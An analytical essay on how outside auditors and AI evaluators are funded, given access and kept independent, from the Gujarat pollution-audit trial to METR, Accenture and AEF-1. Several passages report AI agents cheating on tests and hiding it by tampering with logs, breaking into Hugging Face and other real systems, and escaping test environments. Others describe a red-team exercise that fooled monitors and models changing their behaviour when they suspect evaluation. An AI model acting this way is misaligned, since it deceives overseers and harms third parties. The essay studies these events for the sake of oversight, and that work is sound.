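Studies of rating agencies and accountants have to rely on changes made for reasons other than research. The strongest evidence on how to pay outside evaluators comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, that changed how environmental auditors got their work and their pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), who reported the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally altered the incentives of outside auditors. When the US Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, it did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former SEC chairmen supported doing so.

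Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

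Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

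1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. In the first year this was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
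4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants in the old system so the researchers could measure how often auditors misreported there.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The evidence was clearest for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, where auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit and the independent engineers found 59%. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

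| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

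Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. This is the trial's most useful result for understanding conflicts of interest, because the auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and the same firm could be honest at one plant and dishonest at another.

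### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, although that estimate was less certain. The difference in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

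The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, which can be explained by how far over the limit many plants were. One common test measures how much oxygen waste water takes up as its contents decompose. At plants that discharged their water without further treatment, the average was 191 milligrams per litre and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations on this test would be about 60 milligrams, which would still leave a plant with average readings at more than four times the limit.

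The worst polluters made most of the reductions because accurate reports exposed them to much harsher penalties than those faced by plants slightly over the limit. When the regulator found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off electricity or other utilities. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10%.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, which account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the average reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believed the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

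Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They warned that these figures depended on strong assumptions, including about how much damage each unit of pollution causes.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial tested the four parts as a package, with a sample too small to test them separately, so it does not show how much each one contributed. This matters to anyone who wants to copy only the central pool or only the random assignment.

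Accuracy pay is the easiest part to assess separately because it started a year after the others. When it began, the pollution levels auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the old system. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Checks may also have helped. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, where they had not previously expected checks.

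The researchers had good reason to expect the parts to depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but faced no risk of a check could keep the extra money and invent the readings. Checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor. Random assignment without a fixed fee would not guarantee auditors enough money to do the work.

Auditors in the new system still needed the plants' cooperation. The auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants in the new system submitted no audit, a similar share to that before the trial. Funds raised for the study paid the auditors, so a permanent scheme would need a lasting source of money.

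Pollution is also easier to check than many other things auditors judge. An engineer can repeat a water test ten days later, whereas a credit rating may take years to prove wrong. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues noted that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What India did next

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In August 2025 India's national government issued its own rules for environmental auditors. These adopt one part of the trial by requiring that auditors be assigned at random (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They also bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit.

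The rules leave open the most important question about money, which is how companies pay their auditors. The government may issue guidelines on audit fees and payment, but the rules do not require a central pool. They also list audits assigned by a company among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Unless the guidelines settle this, companies may still find ways to choose their auditors.

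Enforcement is another weakness. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator already punished severe violations. Mongabay India reported that state pollution boards had 5,671 vacancies among 11,562 approved posts. Boards this short of staff may fail to act even on honest reports.

### The trust that pays Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried to solve the payment problem by funding its Oversight Board through a trust. The board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Users can appeal to the board, which selects the cases it considers most important. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta may reject them.

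In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up an irrevocable trust to fund the Oversight Board, with an initial commitment of $130 million. If the company paid the board directly, it could cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. Trustees control the trust's money and must use it for its stated purpose. Because the trust is irrevocable, the company cannot dissolve it and take the money back. The trustees oversee the board's budget and formally appoint its members. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how that member decides a case.

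The trust gives the board more protection than an ordinary annual contract would. The board used some of this freedom in May 2021, when it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but criticised the company for making it indefinite. But Meta had still shaped the board by appointing the first trustees, choosing the first co-chairs and helping them select the other original members.

The board also depends on Meta for information, and the trust that guarantees its salaries cannot make the company open its records. In the Trump case the board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. Later in 2021 the board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

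Facebook expected the original $130 million to cover at least six years, or about $22 million a year. Meta added $150 million in July 2022. To pay $22 million a year from investment income alone, at a 4% return, the trust would have needed about $550 million at the start, more than four times the original sum. With less than that, the board can safely anger Meta for a few years, but it will eventually have to ask the company for more money.

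## Outside evaluators of frontier AI and what they depend on

Several organisations that no AI developer owns already test frontier models. Their position is roughly that of a safety unit spun off from a developer, so their experience is the best evidence of what such a unit would face. METR, a research nonprofit in California, is the most useful example because it was once part of another organisation, it says it takes no money from frontier developers, and its staff have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

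### METR's separation and its funding

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded ARC to study how to keep AI systems from acting against people's intentions. METR's *Updates*, a list of its announcements, dates the plan to leave ARC to September 2023. That December, the project took its present name and became a standalone nonprofit.

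METR's separation from ARC was not a spin-off in the corporate sense, because a nonprofit has no shares to distribute. It was also easier than separating an evaluation unit from an AI developer would be, because ARC did not sell AI models and so METR never had to judge its own parent's product.

METR depends on donations. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for a joint effort by METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR reported that it had secured around $71 million in commitments in six months.

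METR has said that it does not accept funding from frontier developers, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. In earlier years it used computing credits and model access that developers provided for free. A well-funded tester can replace the credits by paying for the thousands of model runs it may need, but it cannot buy access to a model that the developer has not released.

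A developer therefore cannot punish METR for a critical report by cutting its budget. But donors may have their own interests. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, argues that evaluators are tied to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors' influence is less direct than that of a company paying for its own evaluation, because the company under evaluation does not control the money.

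Personal ties are harder to avoid. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also attacked people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to testing its models. They are right about the expertise, but their reply also implies that evaluators and developers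 recruit from the same few people.

### What METR has seen inside the developers

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access for this work to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how each company used them. METR studied AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

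METR credited this result to the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access, and could state it without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. An evaluator who tests only a finished model can learn what the model is able to do, but has to examine the developer's own monitoring to find out whether the developer would notice misbehaviour.

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attacks almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because a model that has to write out its reasoning leaves similar notes. In October, METR published a similar test at OpenAI. One METR employee and one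 from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let METR report publicly that their monitoring had gaps. This is good evidence that developers will tolerate some outside criticism, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a finding that required delaying a release, because repairing a monitor costs far less than delaying a model.

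METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave the public its most detailed account of a serious incident. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified about it before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In the written version, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports the main figures he gave:

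- OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking abilities.
- Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face "an offshoot" of this larger effort. An investigator who could see only Hugging Face's side of the attack might have missed the cheating.

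METR could investigate the incident because OpenAI had asked it to. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The senators had little more power over the company that day. They invited its chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear, according to the subcommittee's chairman.

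METR wants outside investigators to have broader access after the worst incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. The true number may be much higher. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies might never report many such incidents.

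Public funding does not guarantee access either. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so no developer pays it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute later reported results from a pre-release version of another Anthropic model, so the refusal was not permanent. But the British government had no more say over the timing than a private evaluator would have had.

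### How Anthropic came to pay Accenture

In his September 2026 essay on slowing down AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI made similar promises and later named Apollo Research and Goodfire, an AI research company, among its first embedded assessors.

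Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first partner would be Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess whether they follow their makers' intentions and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for this work over five years. Anthropic's share is about 14 times what METR had just raised from donors.

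Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it said the money should come from a pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic therefore chose and pays its own evaluator, just as a bank hires a rating agency under the issuer-pays model. The pool it would prefer resembles the one that paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial.

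The payments are small for Accenture as a whole. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the work may matter far more to the people who run it, as the Enron account did at Arthur Andersen. That depends on how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic and whether Faculty's managers would keep their jobs if they lost the contract.

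Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to sell services built around Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use them (Anthropic, 2025).

These ties give Accenture mixed incentives. As a customer, it has reason to want strict tests, as the telephone companies that owned Bellcore did, because it would suffer if Claude damaged its systems or leaked its clients' data. But unlike Bellcore's owners, Accenture also earns money by recommending the product, and it could lose clients over a public report that Claude was unsafe. It therefore has good reason to find problems and report them to Anthropic, but less reason to make them public.

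Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) lists the qualities Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs. It says that, to be independent, evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's size helps it meet the financial condition. It seems less likely to meet the operational one, because it has built one of its main services around Claude and would have trouble replacing Claude quickly.

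As part of the October announcement, Anthropic also gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to many of its internal tools. METR can publish its risk assessments without a company veto, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

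METR and Faculty will thus work for the same developer on different financial terms. If they examine the same models, researchers could compare their reports much as they have compared Moody's and S&P's ratings from the 1970s, when only one of the two agencies charged the companies it rated. The comparison would be rough, because METR and Faculty have different expertise and may study different risks.

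### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

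The companies feared that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having a developer's employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure has a serious drawback if it applies to whole organisations and not just to individuals, because an evaluator limited to one developer would have no others to study if it lost access to that one.

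Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over evaluators' publications as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its work, because evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when the cuts are large.

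Anthropic's reply describes its practice more accurately than its contracts. A week later, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on whether the company's models might act against their makers' intentions when the stakes were high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had done the work under earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But METR, which had a long relationship with the company, had still written the review under terms that allowed Anthropic to block it.

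In November METR published another assessment of Anthropic under its newer terms. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is a risk because faster research could produce dangerous models before anyone has prepared for them. The table compares the terms and the results.

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could examine | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other unpublished data |
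| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Remove unpublished information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The evaluators had more freedom in November, but readers got less of the evidence. Both can be true because an evaluator who sees little confidential information gives the developer little to remove. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

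That right is valuable because it lets readers know when a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see, but they still cannot check the conclusion. This limitation was serious here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain what it meant. Another expert might have weighed it differently.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might prefer that such a finding not be published, but Anthropic did not stop it.

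### Trade secrets, security and the value of close access

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some things secret. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its training methods and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

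Secrets can also leak from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But an organisation that has studied the internal models of four developers is an obvious target, and it may be easier to break into than the developers themselves.

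Commercial secrecy is harder to defend when the secret is evidence of danger. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. METR's November assessment is an example. If AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, the public has reason to know by how much, but rivals would also like to know how Anthropic is doing it. Outside readers cannot tell whether a particular cut protected a technique or spared the company embarrassment.

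The 1996 rules for equipment certifiers such as Bellcore protected manufacturers' secrets but let outsiders audit the criteria. AI evaluators do not yet have comparable criteria. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks this gap is more basic than the dispute over contracts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the industry's talk of verifying and auditing safety is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Developers report results from alignment tests of their models, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. If the methods are this unsettled, other researchers need to see the evidence as well as an evaluator's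 verdict.

Her objection weakens Anthropic's case for sharing conclusions instead of evidence, but it does not make close access less useful. Evaluators need more information when they lack reliable tests, because they have to base their judgment on many sources. METR based its conclusion about rogue deployments on its own tests, incident reports, information about how the models were built, and the companies' accounts of how their monitoring worked. METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its release, since a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer uses it. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, made a related recommendation to the Senate, calling for independent evaluation throughout a model's development.

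Working inside a developer carries risks. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them, adopt their assumptions or hope to join them. The company also gains credibility from the evaluators' presence, whatever they find. For now the results favour taking these risks, because METR's inside work has exposed weaknesses and led to a public disagreement with Anthropic that testing the finished model could not have produced. Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests also let a second evaluator check the first one's work.

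### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has issued a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their reports, as METR did with its Frontier Risk Report.

According to the passages Bak-Coleman quotes, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

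The rule against financial control does not necessarily rule out a fee, because a company can pay a supplier without controlling it. But if the fee is so large that the evaluator cannot afford to lose it, the developer has a form of control without owning any of the evaluator. How large the fee must be depends on the evaluator's other income and the length of the contract, so one would need to know both to apply the rule to Faculty.

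Of Bak-Coleman's objections, the easiest to address concerns employment. The checklist covers only simultaneous jobs, so it leaves out an evaluator who has just left the developer, recently advised it or hopes to join it. Medical and scientific journals normally ask about earlier ties as well, and the journal PNAS asks about the previous four years. He gives two examples from METR's work. One person on the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.

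Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. But disclosure is a weak remedy when someone is negotiating a salary with the company under assessment. The obvious alternative is to take that person off the project. This would be difficult in a field with so few experts, but replacing one team member is easier than persuading readers that the talks did not affect the assessment.

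He also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly prevent a developer from controlling an evaluator that assesses its rival. His closest real example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, OpenAI has reason to worry about what a company partly owned by its main competitor might learn, and Goodfire has an interest in pleasing a shareholder as well as a client.

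Bak-Coleman's criticism about future access is the most important for a separated safety unit. AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of another invitation to influence the current evaluation. He gives the invented example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he fears the company will not invite him back otherwise. The developer can have this influence without making a threat, as long as it is free to choose someone else next time.

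Donations do not protect an evaluator from the pressure to stay on good terms with developers. Suppose a nonprofit with five years of funding studies four developers and publishes a damaging report on one, which then refuses to work with it again. The nonprofit can still pay its staff, but it can no longer examine the company whose problems it understands best. Its donors may also question paying for inside assessments it can no longer carry out. A rule about a single evaluation cannot solve this, because the developer refuses further access after that evaluation has ended. The evaluator would need either a long contract that barred the developer from ending it over the findings, or a legal right to return.

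### What audit laws settle and what they leave to contract

Most of these arrangements in the United States are voluntary. In October Anthropic said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The White House's framework for testing AI is also voluntary, and a White House official told Curi that the leading companies should first agree on what they want. Henry Papadatos, the director of the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' new openness but objected that it depended entirely on their goodwill.

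Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Compulsory audits remove one source of developers' leverage over auditors, because a developer can no longer respond to a harsh auditor by skipping the audit. The yearly schedule also fits METR's preference for assessing companies at regular intervals. But developers now release several models a year, so an annual audit cannot replace tests of each one.

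A compulsory yearly audit can be worth little if the company chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's old system showed. A duty to have an audit does not by itself stop the developer from choosing the auditor, secure the auditor's fee, or settle how much the auditor can see. Reading a company's risk report and spending months among its engineers could both reasonably be called an independent audit, and METR's two reviews of Anthropic show how different the results can be. Unless the law or regulators fix these terms, the developer and the auditor will negotiate them, and the developer will have the stronger position.

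As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits by people harmed by their models. Official approval would have kept out the least qualified organisations. But developers would have chosen their own certifier, so if the state approved several, they would have competed for developers' business, as rating agencies compete for banks'. The attorney general would have had to notice when a certifier became too lenient and withdraw its approval. This oversight would have been more important because of the legal protection, since a careless certificate could have left victims worse off than no certificate at all.

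The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would impose duties only if Congress passed it. Curi found a general consensus in September that swift action from Washington was unlikely. Until Congress acts, a developer not covered by a state law can settle by contract with its evaluators how they are selected, what access they get and how they are paid.

Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. It would have the power to compel documents and testimony, staff to examine the systems involved, and the ability to bring in outside experts such as METR. They noted that no government agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise to do this. Such a body would give evaluators publicly funded access to a developer that did not want them there. But it would act only after a serious incident, so the developer would still decide what evaluators could see before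 an ordinary release.

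## What a spin-off of a safety or evaluation unit would cut and what it would leave

If an American developer spun off its entire 300-person safety unit, either by choice or because Congress required it, the new company would have its own board. The developer's chief executive could no longer dismiss the testers or set their bonuses. OpenAI's leadership has that kind of power over its Safety Advisory Group, so this would be a substantial change. But the developer would still decide whether to hire the new company, what to show it and whether to follow its advice.

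### Which jobs could leave the developer

Evaluation could most easily move to the new company, since METR and other organisations already evaluate models from outside the developers. The new company would need guaranteed access to models from training onwards, because some dangers require safeguards while a model is still in development.

Safeguards are part of the product, so an outside company could build them only if its staff changed the developer's models and code every day, much as employees do. The developer would therefore have to rebuild its safeguards teams. If 200 of the 300 people did such work, it would need about 200 replacements, and specialists are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. The developer would probably try to rehire some of the people it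 had just spun off.

Research on how training shapes a model's behaviour is just as hard to detach. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without its knowledge, based partly on the specific processes it used to train them. It also considers its own use of the models more likely than its customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment. Researchers at a separate company would need permission to see the training or the internal use. They could still study published models but would have less chance to change how the developer trains the next one.

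The unit's advice on release would lose most of its influence. OpenAI's written rules send its safety group's recommendation to the people who decide, but the same recommendation from a separate company would be a supplier's opinion. A contract could oblige the developer to show an unfavourable report to its board and wait 30 days, but the new company might have to sue its main client to enforce it. A public promise by the developer would be somewhat stronger, because the FTC can treat a false safety claim as deception.

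A law could give the evaluator's advice more weight without letting the evaluator veto a release. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to supply "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers or buyers to decide how to act on it. This division of work is sensible, but it affects a release only if some regulator has the power to delay it.

### Why outside tests of behaviour are not enough

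If the new company could send the developer's model questions and tasks but see only the model's answers and actions, it would be limited to black-box testing, which is becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

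A model can suspect a test and behave no differently. The best evidence that suspicion matters comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3, an older model, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes. The experimenters edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule:

| Change to the model's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
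|---|---|---|
| Removed thoughts about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted thoughts about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The model behaved worse when it did not think about being tested. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning while it worked, so an outsider who saw only its behaviour could not have run it.

Reading a model's reasoning has limits too, because the model can recognise a test without writing that down. Researchers look for this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. In Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, they found unwritten signs of test awareness in 6.5% of cases and written signs in 0.8%.

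Anthropic used similar tools on Mythos 5.2 to ask a narrower question, whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. It did so in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

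Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, to versions with fewer safeguards, and to further training of the model. It also wants them to be able to suppress the model's awareness of tests where the developer can. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment supports its case.

It also proposes a general rule that outside evaluators should get the same access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show they do not need it. A spin-off could make this rule useless, because if all the internal evaluators leave, the developer has none whose access the outsiders can match. The contract would then have to list each kind of access and specify what happens when researchers invent a new one.

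### What the new company would need

| Need | Purpose | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and their internals | Test abilities and detect awareness of tests | The developer |
| Usage logs | Find out what models did outside tests | The developer |
| Computing power | Run tests and search logs | The developer or a cloud company |
| Frontier models as research tools | Write tests and read logs | The developer or its rivals |
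| Secure test systems | Contain dangerous models and protect secrets | The new company, at its own expense |
| Staff with no stake in the developer | Judge it without risking their own savings | A very small labour market |

A separate company could not easily repeat one investigation that Anthropic carried out in 2026. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, and no others as serious.

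At a hypothetical price of 20 cents a transcript, the second stage alone would cost a customer about $1.8 million, while a developer pays only its own computing costs. The new company would also have to choose a model to read the transcripts. The developer's model might share the faults it was looking for, and using a rival's model would mean sending confidential logs to the rival. A downloadable model running on the company's own machines would avoid both problems but would often be less capable.

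Dangerous tests need secure systems. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made with help from the government's cybersecurity centre, including tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests. By October it was able to resume most of its evaluations. A government body can wait out such a pause, but a young company that needs revenue to pay its staff might be tempted to restart too soon.

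The staff's shares are a further difficulty, since many of the 300 would leave holding valuable stock in the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that former developer staff often cannot sell their shares for some time. If a tester held $3 million of the developer's shares and a critical report would reduce their value by 5%, publishing it would cost the tester $150,000.

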